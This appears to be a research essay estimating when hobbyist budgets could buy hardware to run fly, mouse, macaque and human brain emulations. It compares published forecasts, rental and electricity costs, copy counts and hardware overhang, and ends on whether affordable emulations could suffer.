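The next table gives the hardware's rated speeds. The figures for the simplest network assume 0.3% utilisation, the middle of the range that large simulations suggest for point neurons.

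Event-driven code cuts the arithmetic for the five-compartment mouse from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s to about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, but it would use at most a few per cent of the hardware's rated speed. At 2.6% utilisation the two effects cancel, and the hardware still needs a rating of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. That utilisation is a little optimistic, and at 1% every speed date for this model would be about three and a half years later.

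The electrophysiology figures are scaled up from the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. At the same efficiency, running 70 million such neurons in real time would take hardware rated at about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The macaque and human figures are based on Sandberg and Bostrom's synapse shares and are rounded to powers of ten.

| Level of detail | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest spiking network | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, 1.8 TB | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, 240 TB | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, 3,000 TB |
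| Five compartments per neuron | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, 3.5 TB | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, 480 TB | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, 6,000 TB |
| Electrophysiology | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, 40 TB | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, 5,600 TB | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, 40,000 TB |

The memory figures are based on eight bytes per synapse for the simplest network and sixteen for the five-compartment model, because each of its synapses has at least two more changing quantities to store.

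### The dates

The same formula applies to memory, but with a slower trend. In the middle case, the price of memory falls from about $16 a gigabyte now to $2 in 2031, then falls tenfold every 14 years. The five-compartment mouse needs 3.5 terabytes, which would cost about $7,200 in 2031. To fit within $1,500, half of a $3,000 budget, the price has to fall another 4.8-fold, which takes 9.5 years. The memory becomes affordable in 2040 and the processors in 2044, so the buyer has to wait until 2044.

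Each cell below gives that later date and the part of the machine that causes the wait. All the dates assume the middle case and a budget split evenly between processors and memory.

| Animal and level | $3,000 | $30,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, simplest | 2036, memory | 2028, memory | Now |
| Mouse, five compartments | 2044, speed | 2036, speed | Now |
| Mouse, electrophysiology | 2077, speed | 2069, speed | 2056, speed |
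| Macaque, simplest | 2066, memory | 2052, memory | 2031, speed |
| Macaque, five compartments | 2070, memory | 2056, memory | 2040, speed |
| Macaque, electrophysiology | 2094, speed | 2086, speed | 2073, speed |
| Human, simplest | 2081, memory | 2067, memory | 2046, memory |
| Human, five compartments | 2085, memory | 2071, memory | 2050, memory |
| Human, electrophysiology | After 2100, speed | 2094, speed | 2081, speed |

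The later dates, such as 2085, don't follow from any trend that anyone can defend today, so they shouldn't be read as predictions. The entries before about 2045 deserve more attention, and most of them are for mice.

Splitting the budget evenly between memory and speed is rarely best. A buyer short of memory could run an emulation up to four years sooner by spending nearly everything on memory, while one short of speed could gain up to two and a half years by favoring speed.

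The memory dates are also based on the cheapest memory, the kind sold for ordinary PCs. This memory is too slow to run even the simplest mouse emulation in real time. That requires faster memory, such as the shared memory in Apple's larger desktops.

The choice of price trend matters a great deal, as the next table shows for some of the more plausible purchases.

| Purchase | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
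|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, simplest, $3,000 | 2032 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Mouse, simplest, $30,000 | 2027 | 2028 | 2034 |
| Mouse, five compartments, $3,000 | 2038 | 2044 | 2058 |
| Mouse, five compartments, $30,000 | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Macaque, simplest, $30,000 | 2038 | 2052 | 2073 |
| Macaque, simplest, $1 million | 2030 | 2031 | 2045 |
| Human, simplest, $30,000 | 2045 | 2067 | 2092 |
| Human, simplest, $1 million | 2036 | 2046 | 2065 |
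| Human, five compartments, $1 million | 2041 | 2050 | 2070 |

The slow case delays these dates more than the fast case brings them forward, mainly because memory in the slow case stays expensive until 2030 and then gets cheaper very gradually. Even then, an enthusiast with $30,000 could afford to run the simplest mouse emulation by 2034.

### What moves the dates most

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a tenfold increase in complexity would add only about five years to the wait, so exact numbers weren't necessary. A tenfold error now adds more, because making up for it takes 3.3 doublings, which is 8.3 years for processors in the middle case and 14 years for memory.

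The same rule applies to utilisation, the share of the hardware's rated speed that a program can use. The worked example assumed 100%. At 10%, it would need 3.3 more doublings, which would move its two dates from 2034 to 2040 and from 2038 to 2047. Programs that skip idle synapses need about one-fortieth of the arithmetic for this model, which removes 5.3 doublings.

The next table starts from the five-compartment mouse on a $3,000 computer, with its date of 2044, and changes one thing at a time.

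| Change | New date |
|---|---|
| Simplest spiking network instead | 2036 |
| Electrophysiology instead | 2077 |
| Speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years | 2040 |
| Speed per dollar doubles every 3 years | 2048 |
| Memory prices follow the fast case | 2044 |
| Memory prices follow the slow case | 2058 |
| Program uses ten times more of the rated speed | 2040 |
| Program uses ten times less of it | 2052 |
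| Program updates every synapse at every step, at the same utilisation | 2057 |
| Buyer pays the RTX 5090's November 2026 price for speed | 2048 |
| Emulation runs ten or a hundred times slower than real time | 2040 |
| Budget of $30,000 | 2036 |

The level of detail affects the date most. For the same animal and budget, an emulation that includes electrophysiology becomes affordable 41 years later than the simplest network. Any plausible disagreement about chip prices would shift the date far less. Because the level of detail matters so much, Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

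Memory prices come second. Several of the improvements in the table bring the date no earlier than 2040, because that is when enough memory becomes affordable. Faster chips or better programs can't help a buyer who can't afford the memory to store the synapses. Storing each synapse in half the space would make enough memory affordable about four years sooner.

Simulating a body and its surroundings would add to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a virtual world convincing to all of a human's senses would need several hundred trillion FLOP/s, and a detailed human body about a hundred trillion more. That is very little compared with their figures for a human brain, but a lot compared with the simplest mouse emulation, which needs hardware rated at 700 trillion FLOP/s. A hobbyist would presumably settle for a game engine, which costs almost nothing to run but would give the mouse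 a much less detailed world.

### Patience and rent

Running an emulation slower than real time reduces the processing speed it needs but not the memory. Running it ten times slower shortens a buyer's wait for affordable processors by 8.3 years, and running it a hundred times slower shortens the wait by 16.6 years. If memory is the obstacle, running slowly doesn't shorten the wait unless the buyer stores the synapse data on a drive instead of in memory.

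With that move, a gaming PC with a fast 2-terabyte drive could already run the simplest mouse network, though slowly. The simplest human network would need about 1,500 such drives, which would cost $375,000 at an assumed $250 each. A budget of $1 million would leave over $600,000 for a few hundred computers to read them. In theory, that budget is already enough to run a human-sized network, at best 130 to 500 times slower than real time.

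Renting brings the dates forward even more, because the customer pays for hours instead of years. At mid-October's $2.74 to $3.53 an hour for an H100, these are the rents for running each brain in real time:

| Brain | H100s needed | Rent per hour | What a budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, simplest | 23 | $63 to $81 | $3,000 pays for 37 to 48 hours |
| Mouse, five compartments | 150 | $410 to $530 | $3,000 pays for about 6 hours |
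| Macaque, simplest | 3,000 | $8,200 to $10,600 | $30,000 pays for about 3 hours |
| Human, simplest | 37,500 | $103,000 to $132,000 | $1 million pays for 8 to 10 hours |

So a hobbyist who wants to run a mouse for a weekend does not have to wait for cheaper hardware. The two larger rentals are less realistic, because a company with thousands of connected processors normally wants a contract for months and would want to know who the customer was. Renting is also a poor way to run an emulation long-term. A year of the simplest mouse would cost over $550,000 even at the lower rate, while running a machine at home would cost only the electricity.

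Forty-one people answered Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), a question on a public forecasting site. Their median estimate of the rent for one subjective hour of a human emulation was about $7,570, and the middle half of their estimates ran from $124 to $390,000. The median is about a fifteenth of the present rent for the simplest model. That looks high for a technology that forecasters on the same site don't expect until the 2070s. If rents followed the price of memory in the middle case, an hour of the simplest human model would cost about $15 by then. The forecasters may expect a much more detailed model, or much slower progress in hardware.

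### Why published forecasts differ

Most forecasts estimate when a well-funded project will first emulate a human brain. The best-known quantitative forecast is Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). It ran 100,000 scenarios, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, to see how the results spread.

In each run of the model, an emulation arrives when three things are ready, the first of which is hardware. The model selects a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology and typically varying by one level either way, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. It then calculates the year when that budget buys enough speed, using a curve for computing prices that eventually flattens out.

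The second requirement is scanning. Serious work on it starts sometime in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about a decade. The third is the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg used a very wide spread for this, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no good way to estimate it.

The median arrival date was 2064, and half the scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The arrival dates exclude the fifth of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough.

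Under the formula used here, a project with $32 million, the middle of Sandberg's budget range, could afford to run a human emulation at the electrophysiology level in 2069, close to his median. The match is partly luck, since he assumed a lower demand for computing and a different price curve. But it shows that the budget explains much of the gap between his date and a hobbyist's. A person with $3,000 has about 10,500 times less money, a difference of 13.4 doublings, which adds 33 years in the middle case.

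Sandberg also left out memory, because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing was, as the 2008 roadmap had found. That was reasonable in 2014 but now looks wrong for simple models. Memory determines ten of the twelve dates above for a macaque or a human at the two simpler levels.

More recent forecasts focus less on hardware. Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. The money would go largely to microscopes, tissue and recordings. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic and says that the mouse could easily take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more.

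Neuroscientists as a group are more cautious. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, some of whom specialise in how brains store memories. The median respondent expected an emulated worm in about 2045, a mouse in about 2065 and a human in about 2125. The 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) are in between, with an estimate of November 2073.

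| Source | What the date means | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | A project with $1 million to $1 billion for computing succeeds | Not estimated | 2064 |
| Schons | A project costing $1 billion (mouse) or tens of billions (human) succeeds | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Somebody achieves it | About 2065 | About 2125 |
| Metaculus | Somebody achieves it | Not estimated | 2073 |
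| Middle case, five compartments | $1 million buys the hardware | Now | 2050 |
| Middle case, five compartments | $3,000 buys the hardware | 2044 | 2085 |

For the human, every published date in the table comes before a $3,000 computer could run the five-compartment model, except the neuroscientists'. There would probably be years in which only institutions could run one. The mouse is different. Hardware for it is already within a small company's budget, and an enthusiast's budget will probably stretch to it before anyone has a mouse to emulate. (The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years just to map the wiring.)

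Sandberg pointed out that if hardware arrives last, emulations of smaller animals give plenty of warning before larger ones become affordable. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough can come suddenly, after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress. By these dates, the mouse falls into the second case, with affordable hardware arriving before the neuroscience.

### How far can the trends be trusted?

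Exponential trends may not last, and Sandberg's own results show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. When he fitted the same kind of flattening curve to an older set of computer prices, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. When he used a plain exponential instead, which never flattens, the median moved to 2115. The exponential gave a later date because it followed the slow growth of the whole historical record, while the flattening curves picked up the faster growth after 2000.

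The choice of curve can move a date by fifty years, but it doesn't affect all the dates equally. The best long record for graphics cards covers 2006 to 2021, when their speed per dollar doubled about six times. Running the simplest mouse on a $3,000 computer would take three more doublings, and the five-compartment mouse would take four at $30,000 or seven at $3,000. Those are modest extrapolations, but the five-compartment human would take 17 doublings at $3,000, almost three times as many as the record contains, so a forecast of its date is close to useless.

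Electricity could rule out a home emulation even if hardware prices kept falling. At the RTX 5090's efficiency, hardware rated at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s would draw about 55 kilowatts, while an ordinary household socket supplies 1.5 to 3 kilowatts. Efficiency would have to improve roughly 20- to 35-fold by 2044, which seems achievable but is not guaranteed. The five-compartment human emulation would draw 55 megawatts at today's efficiency. Many of Sandberg's scenarios after 2050 approach or pass the Landauer limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit. Progress beyond that limit would need a different kind of computing.

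A more basic objection is that brain emulation is held back by data rather than hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Emulating a worm needs very little hardware, yet the ten forecasters listed on the page for Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) don't expect a digital worm with 90% of the animal's behaviour until 2063. The tables can still be used to estimate the earliest date an emulation would be affordable, but not to forecast when hobbyists will run mice. The earliest affordable date is the more useful figure for judging how long a safeguard based on cost would last.

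All these dates could be too late, because AI is likely to be very capable before anyone emulates a human and might speed up the work. On Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first way to reach human-level digital intelligence. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because much of it is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

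AI could improve the software much sooner, but even a tenfold gain in utilisation would bring the five-compartment mouse on a $3,000 computer forward only from 2044 to 2040, because memory would still be the limit. To bring the date forward further, AI would have to find a way to store the mouse's synapses in far fewer bytes, or show that the emulation could work without many of those synapses.

The forecast would suffer most if a faithful emulation needs more biological detail than any of these models contain. At the metabolome level, where the model also tracks small molecules, a mouse needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s for arithmetic alone. Even $1 million wouldn't buy that until after 2070 in the middle case, and low utilisation would add decades. If the sceptics about simple models are right, a private mouse emulation is a long way off. If they are wrong, the first hobbyists able to afford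 one could probably run it on the next computer they buy.

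## How many copies could one person run?

A top gaming graphics card can probably already run several fruit-fly brain models at once, and better software might raise that to about fifty. The first mouse or human emulation that someone can afford will take up most of the machine it runs on, unless hardware becomes cheap long before anyone works out how to build the emulation. Hardware looks likely to become cheap that early for the mouse, and an enthusiast could then run dozens of mice as soon as mouse emulation is possible.

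### Flies on one card

The number of copies a machine can run in real time is its memory divided by the memory one copy needs, or its usable speed divided by the speed one copy needs, whichever is smaller.

A fly's 50 million synapses take up 0.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each, so the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090 can hold 80 separate fly emulations. Speed limits the number further, to between 5 and 50. Updating one fly's neurons takes roughly 20 billion operations a second, and simple brain models typically reach 0.1 to 1% of the card's rated speed of 105 trillion.

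The published speed tests ran one fly at a time and support the lower end of the range. The home-built fly with a webcam for eyes ran at 1.46 times real-time speed on an RTX 3070 Ti. An RTX 5090 reads its memory about three times as fast, so it might run four flies in real time with the same program. Running 50 would require a program that advances many flies in each step, because starting each step takes up much of its time. GeNN, the simulator Knight and Nowotny used, has a batch mode that works this way, but the figure of 50 is untested.

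### Copies or speed

A card that can run ten flies in real time can also run 80 at an eighth of that speed. Either way, it simulates a total of ten hours of fly activity per hour. The owner could also store 5,000 flies on a 2-terabyte drive and have a program load each one in turn, run it for a second and save it again, but together they would still get at most ten hours of activity per hour.

For most purposes, simulated hours per dollar is therefore a better measure than the number of copies. Shiller faces a similar problem in counting digital minds, because one AI model on one group of processors might play a hundred different virtual friends. He counts the friends as users see them, but notes that counting total computation would avoid having to decide what an individual is. Measuring simulated hours also avoids that decision, and the result is easier to interpret than a number of operations.

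With existing software, simulating a fly for an hour on an RTX 3070 Ti, which draws up to 290 watts, uses about 3.6 cents of electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fruit fly lives for about two months, so simulating a whole lifetime would cost around $50. On an RTX 5090 rented at the lowest listed rate of 14 cents an hour, a dollar buys about 29 fly-hours if the card runs four flies, or more than 350 if it runs 50. A dollar spent renting H100s buys about 50 seconds of the simplest mouse emulation.

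The next table gives the electricity for one simulated hour. The mammal figures assume the RTX 5090's efficiency and leave out memory and cooling.

| Emulation | Power for real time | Electricity per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, existing program on an RTX 3070 Ti | 0.2 kilowatts | 4 cents |
| Mouse, simplest | 4 kilowatts | $0.70 |
| Mouse, five compartments | 55 kilowatts | $10 |
| Macaque, simplest | 550 kilowatts | $100 |
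| Human, simplest | 7 megawatts | $1,300 |
| Human, five compartments | 55 megawatts | $10,000 |

A living human brain runs on about 20 watts. In most scenarios in Sandberg's 2014 model, the first human emulation needs far more power than that, and in a few it needs more electricity than the world produces.

Running an emulation slowly on a cheap machine saves money on hardware but uses more electricity. A home PC that reads a mouse's synapses from a solid-state drive would take 130 to 500 hours to simulate one hour. If it drew 150 watts, the electricity would cost $3.50 to $13.50, at least five times as much as on the faster hardware.

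### Sharing one connectome

Copies of a brain emulation can share one connectome as long as their synapses never change, much as many chats with a language model share one set of weights. Each copy then needs its own memory only for the current state of its neurons, such as their voltages and inputs. At 20 bytes per neuron, that is about 3 megabytes for a fly, so nearly 10,000 flies would fit in the memory of an RTX 5090. If the card could run 50 flies in real time, 10,000 would each run 200 times slower than real time.

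Sharing memory between copies matters more for the mouse, because its synapses take up so much of it. The first copy needs 1.8 terabytes, but each extra one adds only 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth as much. The 55 gaming cards that can hold one mouse are fast enough to run about eight, so a club that had assembled them for one mouse could run about seven more, paying only for the extra electricity.

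Sharing synapse data between copies saves little time, however. A language model can read each weight from memory once and use it for many chats, but the same neuron fires at different moments in different emulated mice. If a neuron fires once a second and the program advances in steps of a millisecond, the neuron fires in one step out of a thousand, so the program would seldom need the same synapses for two of the eight mice in the same step. Each memory read would regularly serve several mice only if thousands of copies ran together.

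As copies learn, they become different from one another, so each needs its own synapse strengths. They can still share the list of which neurons connect, unless they grow new synapses. Sharing the list roughly halves the memory per copy, so a 32-gigabyte card could hold about 160 fly emulations that learn, instead of 80.

A more efficient program would store only the synapses that have changed since the copy was made. If one synapse in a hundred had changed, each mouse would need about 18 gigabytes of its own, and a hundred such mice would together take up about as much memory as the original. The saving disappears once about half the synapses have changed, so young copies need much less memory than old ones. An owner could keep memory use low by regularly deleting the copies and restarting them from the same saved state.

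Two copies with the same synapses, starting state and inputs would do exactly the same thing, unless the program added random noise. To get different behaviour, the owner has to give them different experiences or different noise. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) suggests that AI trained on real connectomes might learn to generate new ones that are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. If the generated brains worked, a hobbyist could run many different mouse emulations without anyone scanning more than a few mouse brains.

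### From one copy to many

If a budget buys one copy today and speed per dollar doubles every d years, the same budget buys 2<sup>t/d</sup> copies after t years. After ten years, that is about 60 copies at AI companies' recent doubling time of 1.7 years, or 16 at the middle case's 2.5 years. Memory prices fall more slowly, tenfold every 14 years once the shortage ends, so if each copy needs its own memory, the number of copies grows only about fivefold in ten years.

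The next table starts from the year each purchase first becomes possible in the middle case, and assumes the owner spends the same amount on a new machine ten years later.

| Purchase | First copy | Learning copies ten years later | Copies with fixed synapses ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, simplest, $30,000 | 2028 | 14 | 25 |
| Mouse, simplest, $3,000 | 2036 | 5 | 23 |
| Mouse, five compartments, $3,000 | 2044 | 10 | 16 |
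| Human, simplest, $1 million | 2046 | 5 | 60 |

The number of learning mice grows faster in the top row than below because memory is unusually expensive now and should get cheaper quickly when the shortage ends. In the bottom row, memory delays the first human emulation. By the time $1 million buys enough memory for one, the same budget buys enough computing speed for about four, so the owner could immediately run four emulations if they shared one connectome and never learned.

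### Why the last obstacle matters

These numbers assume that somebody already has an emulation to run. An emulation requires a connectome, a working model of the neurons and enough computing power, and the number of copies at the start depends on which of the three becomes available last.

Shulman and Sandberg made the argument about AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), in response to a common forecast that processing power would soon overtake the human brain's and become cheap, and that human-level software would follow within two decades. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains that the software might take longer because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done one after another. As a result, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't replace 1,000 working for ten.

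If powerful enough hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first successful project will be using nearly all the computing it can afford, leaving little for more copies. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. If software is the last requirement, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, so the first working program can run in many copies or at high speed almost at once. Sandberg calls this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang" and says it applies to brain emulations too.

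Part of the evidence for this is weaker now. Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without making machines more intelligent to anything like the same degree, but much of the progress in AI since then has come from using more computing power. The argument is stronger for emulations, since decades of cheap, fast computers have not produced a convincing emulation of a roundworm.

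Sandberg's 2014 model measures the overhang for human emulations by how many $1 million could run when they first become possible. When hardware was the last obstacle to fall, the money could run one at most, and as little as a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience was last, it could often run hundreds, and in the top quarter of cases billions, though Sandberg doubted that those extreme results deserved much weight. Which obstacle will fall last is also uncertain. Hardware was usually last in his main scenarios, but when he used an older set of computer prices, it was last in 32% of cases and neuroscience in 51%.

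The billions probably overstate the risk for another reason. They come from scenarios in which the brain turns out to be simple to run but neuroscientists take a long time to find this out. Sandberg drew the level of detail and the time needed for neuroscience independently, but if simple models keep failing, that is evidence that an emulation needs more detail, which would use up the spare hardware. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to simulate molecules. If he is right, there will be no overhang this century.

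### What a mouse connectome costs

For the mouse, the order depends partly on when somebody maps the brain, and the estimated cost of mapping it has fallen a lot in three years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, according to Schons. Paying people to proofread the software's tracing of neurons would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the project could take 17 years. The proofreading estimate may have been too low, since Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse.

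AI has since made proofreading much cheaper. Google's PATHFINDER, a neural network trained to recognise the shapes of real neurons, rejects implausible joins that people used to find. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would bring Wellcome's figure down to between $90 million and $260 million. His figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, allows a rough check. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours. If those are hours of human work at $30 each, the cost is around $200 million.

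The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each one its own combination of protein tags, enlarges the tissue with a swelling gel, and photographs it in colour with ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio (2024) expected the method to make whole-brain connectomes at least 100 times cheaper.

| Estimate | First mouse connectome |
|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2 to $21.3 billion |
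| Wellcome's imaging, with proofreading cut 80-fold | $290 to $560 million |
| Schons | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions, then tens of millions for each later one |
| Marblestone and Payne | About $30 million |

The lowest figure, $30 million per brain, comes from *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, in which Marblestone and Payne propose that the American government spend $150 million on mapping five brains in five years. The animals would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, and the male mouse would be ready by the end of the second year. Payne runs E11 Bio and the two were asking for money, so the figure is best read as a target. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues show the cost of connectomes approaching $1 per neuron by 2030, which would be $70 million for a mouse.

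Actual projects are moving more slowly. The American programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Schons says the programme plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a full map by 2033. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes newly funded plans by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit-fly connectome, to use his imaging method across biology. A complete mouse map in the mid-2030s seems plausible, and a rich funder could make it happen sooner.

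### Which comes last for the mouse and the human?

The neuron model will probably be the last part of a mouse emulation to be ready. Jain and Lichtman hope AI can infer the parameters missing from a wiring map after training on tissue whose activity researchers recorded before mapping its wiring. But Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for some time, so modellers will have to extrapolate from small samples.

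By about 2028, $30,000 should buy the hardware to run the simplest mouse model. The longer the model takes to arrive after that, the more mice an enthusiast can run when it does. The next table shows how many, again for the simplest network in the middle case. Its arrival dates are an optimistic forecast like Schons's, a middling one, and the median answer in the survey of neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues.

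| Working mouse model arrives | $3,000, learning | $3,000, fixed synapses | $30,000, learning | $30,000, fixed synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2045 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 160 |
| 2065 | 110 | 4,000 | 1,100 | 40,000 |

The bottom row requires 15 more doublings of speed per dollar, so it shows only what would happen if the trend somehow continued. The middle row is more believable. In that case, a committed enthusiast would go from running no mouse emulations to running dozens in the time it takes to download a file. The overhang is smaller if the working model needs five compartments per neuron, and if it needs hundreds, there is no overhang until well after 2065.

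The order is harder to guess for a human. Scaling up from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He also expects the first human emulation to cost only tens of billions in total, so he must expect scanning to become much cheaper. Jain and Lichtman note that the human samples mapped so far are about a cubic millimetre, a millionth of a brain. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told The New York Times (2025) that the barriers to mapping a mouse brain were starting to fall, but said of the human brain, "We are not going there anytime soon."

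If Schons is right that the biology will be ready in the late 2040s, the hardware will be ready at about the same time for a buyer with $1 million, who could run one to four copies of the simplest model. A hobbyist with $30,000 would have to wait another 20 years. If the biology takes until 2125, as the median neuroscientist expects, the hardware will almost certainly be ready first, and nobody can say how many copies it would run. Sandberg points out that if scanning is the last obstacle, many emulations may be copied from a few brains. If a scan costs $100 billion, the first thousand emulated people could well be copies of the same person.

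### Stolen computers

A person could also run copies on other people's computers by breaking into them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks of human emulation depend heavily on whether thieves can steal processing time. If owners can protect their computers, they write, emulation is comparatively safe, and developing it openly would make it safer still. If computers are always easy to break into, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries, and openness may make matters worse. They tentatively favour openness because there are some arguments that the computers running emulations can be made secure.

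They also think emulation would probably be safer if it came early, for much the same reason as Shulman and Sandberg, which is that slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. That might be better for the balance of power, but it would be worse for preventing cruelty, since more minds could be mistreated from the beginning.

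Attackers have already hijacked computers on the necessary scale. Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulating a million machines to investigate botnets* (2010) describes botnets, networks in which an attacker controls parts of tens of thousands of computers and sometimes millions. A million hijacked gaming PCs could run about a million fly emulations. They would be nearly useless for running mice in real time, because a mouse emulation does not fit on one PC and spikes take too long to travel between homes. A thief could try to run each mouse slowly from its host's drive, but it would take up 1.8 terabytes, and many owners would notice.

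This protection ends when a whole mouse brain emulation fits on an ordinary PC. Each hijacked machine could then run one by itself, so a thief could go from running almost none to running one per machine. In the middle case, new $3,000 computers reach that point in about 2036, and typical home computers some years later. Hijacked cloud accounts are a nearer danger because they come with fast connections between processors, though the account holder would soon see the bill.

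However, theft of computing power may not matter much for private cruelty. Eckersley and Sandberg were worried about people who need more computing power than they own. Someone who wants to mistreat one emulated mouse, or forty, can do it on a computer they bought legally, and better security would only make it harder for anyone else to find out.

### Every gaming card in the world

A reasonable guess is that 200 million graphics cards are privately owned, since manufacturers sell tens of millions a year and people keep them for several years. If the average card has 8 gigabytes of memory and a rated speed of 10 trillion FLOP/s, together they have 1.6 billion gigabytes and 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

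Those cards could emulate between 100 million and a billion flies in real time while running at 0.1 to 1% of their rated speed. The programs and data for this already exist.

The same cards would have enough memory for about 900,000 of the simplest mouse emulations. But each mouse would be spread over 225 homes and would run at least 50 to 100 times slower than real time, so together they would equal only about 9,000 to 18,000 mice running in real time. If one PC in ten had a fast 2-terabyte drive to spare, 20 million mice could run at once on separate drives, each 130 to 500 times slower than real time. Together they would equal 40,000 to 150,000 mice running in real time.

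All the gaming cards in the world have enough memory for about 500 human emulations in the simplest model, with each one spread over 375,000 homes. On 100-megabit connections, just sending the spikes between homes would slow the emulations more than 300-fold. Together, they would then produce about as many hours of human brain activity as one or two living people.

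## Would anything a hobbyist can afford be able to suffer?

The fly models that people run at home in 2026 almost certainly feel nothing. A faithful mouse emulation might be able to suffer, but nobody knows how much biological detail suffering requires. Depending on the answer, hobbyists might be able to afford to run an emulated mouse that suffers as early as 2028, or they might never be able to.

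| What an emulated mouse needs in order to suffer | Affordable for $30,000 | Affordable for $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons that exchange spikes | 2028 | 2036 |
| Five compartments per neuron | 2036 | 2044 |
| Hundreds or thousands of compartments per neuron | 2069 | 2077 |
| The concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Something that no ordinary computer has | Never | Never |

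These are hardware dates for the middle price case. The molecular row assumes that a program uses 1% of the machine's rated speed.

To suffer, an animal must be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that animal, and some of what it feels must be unpleasant. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), philosophers generally think that being able to have experiences such as pain is enough to give a being moral claims on others.

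### The case that the right organisation is enough

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes an animal pull away, guard the wound and avoid the same danger next time. Anything whose parts affect one another in the right way would feel pain, including a computer.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a short argument by Tyler Bancroft that a simulation of a whole brain could be conscious. Most neuroscientists think the brain produces consciousness. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and a computer can solve the equations.

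The last step is open to doubt, because a description of a thing often lacks the thing's properties. In the best-known reply, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing somebody's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbours exactly as the originals did. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that coffee smells good. If the all-silicon brain feels nothing, then either experience vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded slowly while the person noticed no change. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe.

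Some functionalists also argue that it would be arbitrary to discount a mind because of what it is made of. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status.

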